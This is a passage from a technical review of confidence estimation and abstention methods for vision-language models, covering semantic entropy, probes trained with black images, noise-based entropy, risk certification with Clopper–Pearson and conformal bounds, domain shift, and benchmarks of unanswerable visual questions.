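| Gemini 3.8 Flash | .81 | .83 | .75 | .76 | 51% |
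| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .67 | .79 | .66 | .78 | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | .72 | .76 | .71 | .84 | 63% |

For eight of the nine models, semantic entropy was weakest on the cross-modal set, where the image and the question may each be unremarkable on their own. With semantic entropy, differences between models account for 55% of the variation in AUROC and the source of uncertainty for 33%. For the average of four scores based on sampled answers, model differences account for 25% and the source of uncertainty for 57%. Small gaps in the table mean little because each AUROC is uncertain by .04 to .07 in either direction.

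Three models decline nearly half or more of the questions in the image set in words and have a semantic entropy AUROC of .77 (Gemma 4) or below .75 (the other two). For all three, answer length beats semantic entropy. A refusal such as "The picture is too blurry to read the label" is longer than an answer such as "tomato soup", so a word count detects it. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best sampling-based score reached only .67 for Gemma 4 and .51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The corresponding figure was .85 for InternVL3.5, where length was uninformative, so some scores respond to poor images for reasons other than length.

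Refusals may also explain an odd result for P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. On the image set, P(True) had an AUROC of .29 for Gemma 4, which means it was usually higher for poor pictures than for clean ones. A high P(True) is reasonable if the model's answer was that the picture is too blurry, because that answer is probably true.

Wang and colleagues looked more directly at right and wrong answers using CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes whose contents are known exactly. They damaged the images or the questions and looked for answers that changed from right to wrong. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, caused this change in 40.9% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers about object attributes. Across all models, scores and kinds of damage, the rise in uncertainty after the damage separated these new errors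 from the other cases with a median AUROC of only .60. Uncertainty on the damaged input alone did better, at .69.

### Stated confidence and the reasoning behind it

If a model describes the image and reasons before it answers, its stated confidence could draw on that text. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* with Qwen3-VL-4B, which wrote a description, a chain of reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10. They replaced one part with a different version, kept the image and everything else the same, and compared the probabilities of the eleven possible confidence values before and after the change. They counted confidence as nearly unchanged if the Jensen–Shannon divergence was at most .1. The table shows the share of such cases on four sets of mathematical questions with images, both for Qwen3-VL-4B and for a version that other researchers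 had trained to state better-calibrated confidence.

| Part replaced | Original model | After calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The original model's confidence usually changed when the reasoning changed. It was much less sensitive to changes in the answer, which is more worrying because the confidence is supposed to be about that answer. Its insensitivity to the description is harder to interpret, because the model still had the image, and a model that based its confidence on the image would have good reason to disregard a faulty description.

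Yang and colleagues also inserted single errors, such as a wrong count or a false step in the arithmetic, into otherwise correct texts. Across ten benchmarks, the original model's stated confidence was on average only .059 lower for the faulty version, on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors in the description lowered it least. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" also had little effect. Confidence moved by no more than .02 in 78.5% of cases, and it didn't fall systematically.

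Calibration training did, however, clearly improve selective prediction. It raised the AUROC of stated confidence from .537 to .764, averaged over the ten benchmarks, although it also made confidence less sensitive to the text. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can become well calibrated by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. Such a score can be useful on a mixed set of questions, but it will fail on two photographs that share a question and differ only in the relevant detail, just as the question-only selector in the 2022 study had to fail.

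### Training a probe with black images

Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking (BICR), a method by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, uses image removal to train a selector and leaves the VLM unchanged. The selector is a probe, a small neural network that takes the VLM's internal state as input and outputs the probability that the answer will be right.

1. For each training question, the VLM processes the real image and the question. The method stores the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins.
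2. The VLM processes the same question with a black image of the same size, and the method stores the hidden state at the same position.
3. A language model marks the VLM's answer to the real image, giving a label $y$ of 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
4. The same probe scores both states, giving $p^{\text{real}}$ and $p^{\text{black}}$.

Training minimises a sum of three terms,

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{correct}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{Brier}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}.$$

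The first is the usual cross-entropy loss for predicting right or wrong from the real image. The Brier term is the average of $(p^{\text{real}}-y)^2$, which improves calibration. The ranking term applies only to right answers:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}=\frac{\sum_i y_i\,\max\!\big(0,\ \gamma-(p_i^{\text{real}}-p_i^{\text{black}})\big)}{\sum_i y_i}.$$

The penalty is zero when an answer's score with the real image is at least $\gamma$ higher than its score with the black one. With $\gamma=.3$, a right answer that scores .85 with the real image and .75 with the black one adds .20 to the sum. Lowering the score with the black image to .55 removes the penalty.

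If the VLM ignored the image completely, the two hidden states would be identical, so the probe would always give them the same score and the ranking term would have no effect on that example. On questions where the image does matter, the ranking term trains the probe to give low confidence to states typical of a missing image. The probe should then also give a low score when a real photograph produces a similar state. In use, the probe needs only the real image, and it can score a question before the VLM starts generating an answer.

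Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 questions from GQA, a VQA dataset with short, unambiguous answers, and tested it on 30,514 questions from GQA and six other sources, including medical images and financial charts. Averaged over five VLMs, BICR reached an AUROC of .786. The same type of probe trained with only the right-or-wrong loss reached .766, and P(True), which asks the model about its own answer, reached .557. Removing only the ranking term from BICR lowered its AUROC to .753. The black images therefore add two or three points of AUROC, depending on the comparison.

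BICR improved ranking most consistently on GQA and on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. On the harder medical, financial and college-level questions, it mainly improved calibration, which doesn't by itself raise coverage. Only 60 of the test questions were open-ended. The seven competing methods did not include plain sequence probability or semantic entropy.

Wang and colleagues tested all three scores on their benchmark, again using AUROC to measure how well each one separates uncertain questions from clean ones. They used different generation settings for BICR, so its results are only roughly comparable with those of the other scores.

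| Model and score | Image | Text | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, sequence probability | .84 | .88 | .82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy | .85 | .89 | .80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BICR without ranking term | .86 | .87 | .51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BICR | .90 | .89 | .54 |
| Gemma 4 12B, sequence probability | .75 | .79 | .76 |
| Gemma 4 12B, semantic entropy | .77 | .84 | .81 |
| Gemma 4 12B, BICR without ranking term | .83 | .85 | .80 |
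| Gemma 4 12B, BICR | .87 | .87 | .80 |

The ranking term added .04 for both models on poor images, where one would expect it to help. With Qwen2.5-VL, the probe performed close to chance on the cross-modal set, with or without that term. Most of those questions are ambiguous, and a probe has little chance to learn about ambiguity from GQA's unambiguous questions. A usable picture of several objects also looks nothing like a black image. But Gemma 4's probe reached .80 with the same kind of training, so these differences can't fully explain the Qwen2.5-VL result.

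### Is a black image a fair stand-in for no image?

A black picture is an unusual input. A VLM may treat it as a photograph taken with the lens cap on, and its hidden state may then differ from the normal one for reasons unrelated to the missing banana. A probe could satisfy the ranking term by detecting blackness, without learning anything about answers that don't depend on what a real photograph shows.

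The test results suggest that this is not the full explanation. No test question came with a black image, so a probe that had learned only to detect black images would have gained nothing on the test, yet the ranking term improved AUROC. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also picked out questions on which a VLM behaved as if the image made no difference. On these, BICR had a significantly better Brier score than the competing method in 31 of 35 comparisons, though the Brier score reflects calibration as well as ranking.

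They tried four other replacements: a white image, random noise, a blurred copy of the original and a copy with its pixels shuffled. Blurring and shuffling keep the original colours, so they would still reveal that the banana is blue. Black gave the best results on every measure, which makes it the best training signal of the five but doesn't show that a model treats it as the absence of an image.

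Other ways of removing information have their own side effects. Hoche and colleagues leave the image out altogether, which is also unusual for a model trained to answer questions about images. When Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to its own written reasoning, its stated confidence fell slightly as they blocked up to 75% of the text but rose again at 100%, possibly because a prompt with no accessible reasoning is abnormal. The VAUQ method covers only the most relevant regions of the image. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it raised Gemma 4's AUROC on the image set from .79 to .87, but covering random regions achieved .85, so most of that gain didn't depend on finding the relevant regions.

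### Adding noise to the image

Ta and colleagues' visual semantic entropy method makes small changes to the image instead of removing it. It addresses cases where a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, which makes ordinary semantic entropy low.

The system makes ten copies of the image, adds slight random noise to each, and samples one answer per copy without changing the question. It groups the answers by meaning and picks from each group the answer closest to the others as its representative, $p_k$. If group $k$ has a share $w_k$ of the answers and $d$ is the distance in meaning between two representatives, the uncertainty is

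$$U=\sum_{k\neq k'}w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k,p_{k'}).$$

For the blue banana, ten answers sampled from the original photograph might all be "yellow", giving an entropy of zero. If three of the ten noisy copies yield "blue" and the distance between the colours is .9, the uncertainty is $2\times .7\times .3\times .9=.38$. Differences in wording within a group don't add to the uncertainty, because a single answer represents each group.

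The table shows how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones on A-OKVQA. The fourth column gives results for a method that adds noise to the image but keeps the ordinary entropy formula. Ta and colleagues tested it on three models.

| AUROC | Average token probability | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy with noise | Visual semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | .612 | .702 | .761 | .783 |
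| Gemma3-4B | .508 | .732 | .775 | .778 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | .556 | .746 | .788 | .798 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | .593 | .775 | – | .792 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | .634 | .622 | – | .724 |

The method beat average token probability by .09 to .27 and semantic entropy by .02 to .10. Where the comparison is available, the noise accounted for most of the gain over semantic entropy, and the new formula added at most .02. On OK-VQA the gains over semantic entropy were smaller, about .01 for three models and .06 for LLaVA-NeXT.

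Misleading images are the harder test. With noise, AUROC on VILP rose from .535 to .650 for Qwen2.5-VL but only from .660 to .665 for Gemma3. On a second set of misleading images, it rose from .728 to .826 for Qwen2.5-VL and from .700 to .776 for Gemma3. Noise therefore recovers part of the lost signal, though an AUROC of .650 is still poor.

The method may not detect doubt about the relevant part of the image. Ta and colleagues restricted the noise to the objects named in the question or answer and got an AUROC of .791 on A-OKVQA. When they put noise everywhere except on those objects, the AUROC was .752, above the .702 of ordinary semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-VL, so some of the benefit may come from disturbing the model in general.

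Rewording the question in addition to altering the image seems to make confidence scores worse. When Ta and colleagues combined several phrasings of each question with several noisy images, answers with the same meaning came from the same phrasing more often than from the same image, so the score reflects sensitivity to wording more than uncertainty about the image. VL-Uncertainty, which also changes both the question and the image, mostly did worse than semantic entropy in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

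Visual semantic entropy needs ten generations, each from a different version of the image. Like ordinary semantic entropy, it can't rank questions against each other when all ten answers to each question agree.

### Weighting tokens by their dependence on the image

Hoche and colleagues apply the image-removal test to single tokens. For each token of an answer, their method computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence $d_t$ between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the image. It then divides by the total to obtain a weight:

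$$S_t=\frac{d_t}{\sum_i d_i}.$$

Another option is to weight each token by the share of attention the model gives the image when generating it. Both weights make tokens that depend on the image count more toward the answer's uncertainty. In "The banana is blue", nearly all the weight falls on "blue", so the three predictable words barely affect the score. The method needs no training or sampling, but computing the divergence requires a second pass through the model without the image.

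Hoche and colleagues report that the weighting often improves on existing token-level scores, including plain token probability, and that which of the two signals works better depends on the model. They do not claim that the weighting often improves on semantic entropy.

The weights cannot identify an answer that ignores the image, because dividing by the total makes them sum to one however small the image's effect is. Suppose a model wrongly answers "The banana is yellow", with a divergence of .01 for "yellow" and .001 for each of the other words. "Yellow" still gets 77% of the weight, although the image hardly affected it. With a probability of .93 for "yellow" and .99 for each of the others, the weighted average of $-\ln p$ is .06. For the right answer, "The banana is blue", with a divergence of .66 and a probability of .85 for "blue", the average is .16. The right answer still looks more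 uncertain than the wrong one, even though the image affected it far more.

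## What happens when the questions differ from the training data?

An operator chooses a confidence threshold using questions with known answers, then applies it to questions that people ask later. The model usually makes more mistakes if the new questions are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a different source than the training data. The system could handle this by abstaining more often if its confidence fell along with its accuracy. A fixed threshold fails when the same confidence score corresponds to a different chance of being right on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

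### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) measured this failure on text. The answering model, BERT-base, picks its answer from the words of a passage and was trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. The test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, which cover news, trivia and other material. A developer can't know which unfamiliar questions will turn up but can collect some of another kind, so the researchers also provided 2,000 examples from a different one of the five datasets. They averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the two datasets.

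The model was right on 81% of SQuAD questions, on 40% to 48% of the questions in four of the other five datasets, and on 18% in the fifth. MaxProb was lower on unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. At a MaxProb of .6, about 80% of answers were right on SQuAD and 45% on unfamiliar questions. With the threshold set for 20% risk on the mixture of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions, 38% of the answers given were to unfamiliar questions. Only 58% of those were right, compared with 92% on SQuAD.

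Unfamiliar questions hurt MaxProb when they are mixed with familiar ones. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all were unfamiliar, MaxProb did about as well as a trained selector. A model can be overconfident on every unfamiliar question and still rank its answers to those questions well. But in a mixture, an answer to an unfamiliar question with a score of .65 outranks an answer to a familiar question with a score of .60, even though it is much less likely to be right.

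The trained selector, which Kamath and colleagues call a calibrator, is a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are the five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the answer and the passage. The table also includes dropout, measured here as the answer's average probability over 30 runs.

| Method | Coverage at 20% risk | Coverage at 10% risk |
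|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, answering model also trained on unfamiliar examples | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Trained selector, SQuAD examples only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Trained selector, SQuAD and unfamiliar examples | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Dropout average | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Trained selector with dropout scores | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 20% risk, the selector's coverage is 7.8 points higher than MaxProb's, but it gains 5.4 of those points without unfamiliar examples. Removing passage length from its inputs lowers coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%. Because passages differ in length between datasets, length partly reveals which dataset a question comes from. VQA has no passages, so some of the gain may not carry over.

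Unfamiliar examples help most when they resemble the later questions. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use snippets of web pages, each helped with the other, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. Rejecting every question that looks unfamiliar works badly, because the model answers some of them correctly. A detector trained to recognise SQuAD questions could not pick these out, and it reached only 37.9% coverage at 20% risk, ten points below MaxProb.

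Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from grading mistakes. Kamath and colleagues checked by hand 100 confident TriviaQA answers that had been marked wrong, and 62 were valid alternatives or slightly different spans of the right text. On HotpotQA, the figure was 34.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions about images

Dancette and colleagues later used the same mixed design for VQA, while Khan and Fu tested familiar and unfamiliar visual questions separately. Before introducing their own method, which rephrases questions, Khan and Fu tested BLIP, a VLM with about 200 million parameters, fine-tuned on VQA-v2. The familiar questions came from the VQA-v2 validation set. The unfamiliar ones came from OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, and AdVQA, whose questions are adversarial.

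BLIP can write free text, but here it chose the most probable answer from each dataset's standard list. The experiment therefore largely separates the effect of unfamiliar questions from the problems of free wording. The perfect-ranking row below treats each answer as fully right or fully wrong.

| Error rate | VQA-v2 | OK-VQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 16% | 52% | 57% |
| Most confident half | 0.6% | 35% | 40% |
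| Best half under a perfect ranking | 0% | 5% | 14% |
| Most confident tenth | 0.1% | 9% | 31% |

Khan and Fu report in their main text an error rate of about 40% on both unfamiliar datasets after the model rejects half the questions, but their appendix gives 35% for OK-VQA. Harder questions explain only part of either figure. BLIP answers almost half of the OK-VQA questions correctly, so a perfect confidence ranking would leave few errors in the half it keeps. With BLIP's actual confidence scores, a third of the answers kept are wrong.

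The confidence scores fail differently on the two datasets. On OK-VQA, many right answers have low confidence and are mixed in with wrong ones. A strict threshold still works there, but it leaves most questions unanswered. At 10% risk, BLIP can answer 11% of them. On AdVQA, many wrong answers have high confidence, so a stricter threshold removes right answers and still leaves too many wrong ones. Even at 20% risk, BLIP can answer only 1% of the questions.

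A confidence threshold chosen on one dataset would also give a different accuracy on another. BLIP's raw scores all lie below about .07. Its answers on all of VQA-v2 have a mean score of .042, and 84% of them are right. The most confident 30% of its OK-VQA answers have nearly the same mean (.041), but 77% are right. On AdVQA, the most confident 70% have a mean of .042, and only 55% are right.

Khan and Fu rescaled BLIP's confidence scores and found the model systematically overconfident on AdVQA but not on OK-VQA. This finding depends on the scaling factor, which their appendix gives as 12.5, although their rescaled AdVQA scores are about 20 times the raw ones. With a factor of 12.5, the mean confidence of the most confident half of answers would be .60, equal to their accuracy. Calibration on AdVQA may therefore be easy to fix, but rescaling would not reduce the 40% error rate among those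 answers, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change which answers rank highest.

The VQA-v2 results need more caution because the appendix prints identical coverages for BLIP and a second model, ALBEF, in all 90 cells of their VQA-v2 tables, although the two models' coverages differ on the other datasets. BLIP's coverages agree with a separate table of its accuracy at different confidence levels, so the ALBEF table is probably a copy of BLIP's.

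It is also unclear whether the models had seen the validation images during training. Khan and Fu used the developers' official checkpoints, which they describe as fine-tuned on Visual Genome, another collection of annotated pictures, and 440,000 VQA-v2 training examples. That number matches the size of the VQA-v2 training set, but the validation images could still have appeared elsewhere in the models' training. If they did, the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar questions partly reflects whether the models had seen the images before.

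BLIP's 55% coverage at 1% risk is therefore not comparable with results from other studies, such as the 32.2% that Wieczorek and colleagues report for BEiT-3 large. The two studies also used different sets of questions.

### How to certify a threshold

In image classification, a standard way to guarantee a limit on risk is to certify the threshold on labelled examples. The operator fixes a threshold, runs the system on the examples, counts the answers and the errors, and calculates the highest true risk at which so few errors would still be plausible. Geifman and El-Yaniv used such a procedure to get their ImageNet thresholds.

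The calculation is simplest when there are no errors. If the true risk is $R$ and the examples are independent, the chance of $n$ right answers in a row is $(1-R)^n$. To certify a risk of 1% with 95% confidence, a system whose true risk is 1% must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

$$0.99^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1.$$

This gives the 299 error-free answers mentioned earlier. Abstentions don't count towards the 299, so a system that answers a tenth of its questions needs about 2,990 labelled examples.

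Mistakes raise the requirement to 473 answers with one error, 628 with two and 1,049 with five. These numbers follow from the Clopper–Pearson bound. For $k$ errors in $n$ answers and an accepted failure probability $\delta$ (5% here), the upper bound on the risk is the $R$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}R^i(1-R)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

The operator must fix the threshold in advance, because trying 17 thresholds and keeping the best makes it more likely that one passes by chance. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, which raises the requirement from 299 error-free answers to 580.

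Partial marks cause a further difficulty, because Clopper–Pearson counts answers as right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality accepts any loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R\ \le\ \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the average loss on the labelled answers. The price is a wide margin. At 95% confidence, the square root falls to 1% only after 14,979 answers, even if all of them are perfect. *COIN* (2025), which certifies thresholds for question answering with both bounds, describes the Hoeffding bound as typically looser. Sharper bounds for partial marks exist, but the simple form is in use for VLMs too.

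### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods give guarantees for almost any model and any score, but they assume that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Under this assumption, the new question could just as well have been one of the calibration questions.

Conformal prediction, the original method, returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Building the set requires a score for the right answer to each calibration question. In free text, the right answer can be worded in many ways, and Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this scoring intractable in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. Some researchers avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions, as *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) does for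 VLMs. Others sample several answers and assume that the right one is among them. If the samples include the right answer for only 80% of the calibration questions, the method cannot validly guarantee a probability above 80%.

Conformal risk control limits an average loss instead. Let the loss be 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it gives a right one or abstains. Among $n$ calibration questions, let $k(\tau)$ be the number of wrong answers that pass threshold $\tau$. The operator picks the most lenient threshold for which

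$$\frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

and the expected loss on the next question is then at most $\alpha$.

This loss measures wrong answers as a share of all questions, whereas the risk in selective prediction is their share of only the questions the system answers. With 999 calibration questions and $\alpha=5\%$, the rule allows up to 49 wrong answers. If the system answers only 100 of the 999 questions, almost half of its answers can be wrong and the guarantee still holds.

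Xu, Chen and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier conformal abstention method and derive a lower bound on the accuracy of the answers a model gives. Their derivation assumes that the model's true accuracy equals its accuracy on the calibration sample, which a finite sample does not justify. In tests of text-only models on six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were right, so 25.0% were wrong, far above a risk of 1%.

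### Guarantees for what VLMs write about images

Two studies from 2026 apply guarantees of this kind to open-ended VLM output, but both deal mainly with claims in descriptions, such as "there is a kite", rather than answers to visual questions.

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) had five VLMs describe images and split each description into single claims. Each VLM then judged whether its own claims were true. A claim's score is the VLM's probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The system deletes every claim that scores below the threshold and abstains if none remains.

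For each kind of image, the researchers calibrated the method on 400 images and tested it on about 100 others. They aimed for a false-claim rate of 10%. After they corrected for choosing among as many as 20,000 thresholds, the method guaranteed a rate of at most 17%, with 90% probability. They used the Hoeffding bound, which has a margin of 5.4 percentage points for 400 images even before that correction, so the method could not certify a rate of 1% however good the score was.

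An abstention counts as a response with no false claims, which lowers the reported risk. The last column below divides that risk by the share of responses that kept at least one claim. All rows are for LLaVA-1.5, an older open VLM. CLIP similarity is a separate model's score for how well a claim matches the image.

| Images and score | Reported risk | Abstentions | False share where claims remained |
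|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, yes/no score | 5.4% | 25% | 7% |
| Photographs, CLIP similarity | 10.2% | 57% | 24% |
| Invoices, yes/no score | 7.5% | 40% | 13% |
| Invoices, CLIP similarity | 7.3% | 77% | 32% |
| Invoices, token probability | 7.0% | 92% | 88% |

Every row meets the 17% guarantee, but in the last row only eight of 100 responses kept any claims, and on average 88% of the claims in those eight were false. The guarantee therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that at least 83% of retained claims are factual in expectation. This problem doesn't arise when the system never abstains. With Qwen3-VL-8B on photographs, for example, the yes/no score left claims in every response, at a risk of 3.6%.

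In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify the error rate, or risk, among the claims that the system asserts. Their basic score is the drop in a claim's average token log-probability when a black image replaces the photograph. They used 3,000 claims about whether an object is present, each from a different image, and certified thresholds on half of them using Clopper–Pearson bounds with a Bonferroni correction over 17 thresholds. At 90% confidence, LLaVA-1.5 could assert 14% of the claims at 5% risk, 23% at 10% and 28% at 20%. Across 300 random splits, the measured risk on the other half never exceeded the target.

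Another test used claims that the model produced itself. LLaVA-1.5 wrote 1,563 captions, and a parser took one object mention from each. Of these mentions, 20.6% were false. At a certified risk of 10%, the system could assert 24% of the mentions, or 34% if it also examined five enlarged parts of the image. At 5% risk, the procedure certified no claims. The parser ignored colours, counts and positions, so these figures cover only the simplest kind of claim in a caption.

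Adding the enlarged views can also invalidate a certificate. The new score is the highest value over the whole image and its parts, so it is never lower than the old one, and false claims can rise above the threshold along with true ones. When Xu, Wu and colleagues kept the old threshold with the new score, the measured risk exceeded the target in all 300 splits, even though the claims and photographs still came from the same source. Resetting the threshold using the new scores restored the guarantee.

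### What the guarantees require

A certified risk for answers to visual questions depends on several conditions:

- The calibration questions and the later questions must be exchangeable. Clopper–Pearson also requires independent examples, so five questions about one photograph don't count as five separate pieces of evidence. This is why Xu, Wu and colleagues kept one claim per image.
- The operator must fix the model, the score and the candidate thresholds before calibration. Atabuzzaman and colleagues note that fine-tuning, or a new model version behind the same interface, requires a new calibration.
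- The marking rule must be reliable, because the guarantee covers errors as that rule counts them. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, the system became more cautious and abstentions rose from 25% to 54%. A rule that regularly accepts wrong answers could instead make the threshold too lenient.
- The guaranteed quantity must be the error rate among the answers given, without credit for abstentions.

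An operator can freeze the model, check by hand how answers were marked, and choose the right quantity. Exchangeability is much harder to ensure when people keep bringing new kinds of pictures and asking new things about them. Even if the kinds of question stay the same, their proportions can change.

Kamath and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the effect. At the MaxProb threshold that gave about 20% risk on an equal mixture of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions, the model answered 59% of the SQuAD questions and got 8% of those answers wrong. It answered 37% of the unfamiliar questions and got 42% of those answers wrong. The table keeps that threshold and changes only the mixture. Its figures are approximate because the inputs are averages over many experiments.

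| Share of unfamiliar questions | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% | 10% |
| 50% | 48% | 21% |
| 90% | 39% | 37% |
| 100% | 37% | 42% |

A risk certificate computed for an equal mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions would hold for that mixture, but it would be badly wrong if most later questions were unfamiliar. As the unfamiliar share rose to 90%, coverage would fall from 48% to 39%, a small change compared with the rise in risk and so a weak warning of it. The operator could not observe the risk itself, because new questions arrive without marked answers.

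Even when the mixture stays constant, the guarantee covers only average risk, not the reliability of a particular answer. Ortiz points out that this is true of conformal methods in general. In the equal mixture, 42% of the answers the system gives to someone who asks only unfamiliar questions are wrong, although the risk over all users is about 20%.

Neither of the 2026 VLM studies calibrated on one kind of image or claim and tested on another, so although they met their targets, they don't show how the methods would perform on unfamiliar questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes thresholds for text models on held-out data and explicitly claims no conformal guarantee for the resulting risk, for instance when the distribution changes.

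An operator can certify each known kind of question separately, or regularly mark a random sample of recent answers and certify the threshold again. Either way, certifying a 1% error limit at 95% confidence takes at least 299 error-free answers for each kind of question or each new period. If the questions change before the operator has marked that many, the certificate will not cover the current mix of questions.

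## Are questions without an answer the same problem as likely errors?

In image classification, every picture has a label, so the only reason to abstain is to avoid a likely error. But a question about an image may have no answer, because it rests on a false premise ("What colour is the dog's collar?" when there is no dog), asks about something hidden, or belongs to a different picture. A system should decline such questions however capable its model is, but classical selection methods estimate only whether the model's answer is right.

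### Two reasons to abstain

Suppose a photograph shows a market stall with 43 bananas, and next to it a closed lunchbox that its owner says contains one more.

| Question | Model's answer | Does the picture show the answer? | Is the model right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many bananas are on the stall? | 38 | yes | no |
| What colour is the banana in the lunchbox? | yellow | no | probably |

A good error predictor rejects the first answer and accepts the second, because bananas are nearly always yellow. A good detector of unanswerable questions does the opposite. Which one an operator needs depends on what the answers are for. For example, a guess based on other bananas doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the one in the lunchbox has turned brown.

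Benchmarks of unanswerable questions avoid this conflict by counting every substantive answer as wrong, including lucky guesses. Under that rule, a perfect error predictor would also reject every unanswerable question. Real error predictors are imperfect, and Kamath and colleagues found on text that predicting errors does not detect unanswerable questions. *CLIP-UP* (Vardi, Nir and Shamir, 2025) therefore treats unanswerability as a flaw in the input, separate from gaps in the model's knowledge.

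### Unsolvable Problem Detection

Miyai, Yang and colleagues turned the problem into a multiple-choice test in *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024). They altered questions from MMBench, a general test of VLMs, in three ways:

- They removed the right option (820 questions). The sofa is blue, and the model can choose only red, green or white.
- They replaced the options with unrelated ones (919 questions). The question is still about the sofa's colour, but the options are days of the week.
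- They paired the question with an unrelated image (356 questions). The question about the sofa comes with a photograph of a beach.

Each altered question has an unaltered partner. Under the main measure, dual accuracy, a model gets credit only if it answers the original and declines the altered version, so a model that always answers or always declines scores zero. The test also rotates the order of the options, and the model must succeed in every order.

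The first two cases, which make up 83% of the questions, arise only because the model must choose from a list. If it could write its own answer, such as "blue", the question would be answerable. As Vardi and colleagues point out, only a mismatch between image and question can also occur with free-text answers.

### Hidden objects and misleading views

In *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested questions without an answer and likely errors side by side. They built computer-generated rooms and placed a piece of furniture between the camera and a target object, leaving less than 5% of the target visible. Questions about the target's position, depth or size had no answer in the picture, so the right choice was "Cannot determine".

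In a second set, two objects of the same kind, such as two paintings, were both visible, but the camera was much closer to one. The smaller painting could therefore look larger, or two equal ones could look different in size. These questions still have an answer, which other cues in the picture may reveal, but a model is likely to get it wrong.

In the table, precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

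| Model | Precision, hidden object | Recall, hidden object | Abstained, misleading view | Followed the misleading appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.9% | 63.6% | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.9% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.5% | 21.1% | 16.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.7% | 49.4% | 4.8% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 61.8% | 51.4% | 6.2% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.3% | 42.0% | 27.1% | 65.6% |
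| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.4% | 45.5% | 16.4% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 54.0% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 65.7% |

No model exceeded 55% on both precision and recall when declining unanswerable questions. Gemini 3.0 Flash came closest. If 220 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the same share as in the study, it would decline about 113 of those and 70 of the 780 answerable ones.

A model that often declines unanswerable questions may still answer questions it is likely to get wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined half of the questions about hidden objects but only one in twenty of those with a misleading view, although it got most of the misleading-view questions it did answer wrong.

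The models did well when asked only whether the target was visible, so they could often detect that it was hidden, yet they still answered questions about it. In a smaller sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 56% of the unanswerable questions with the picture and 49% without it, so most of its refusals apparently came from the wording of the questions.

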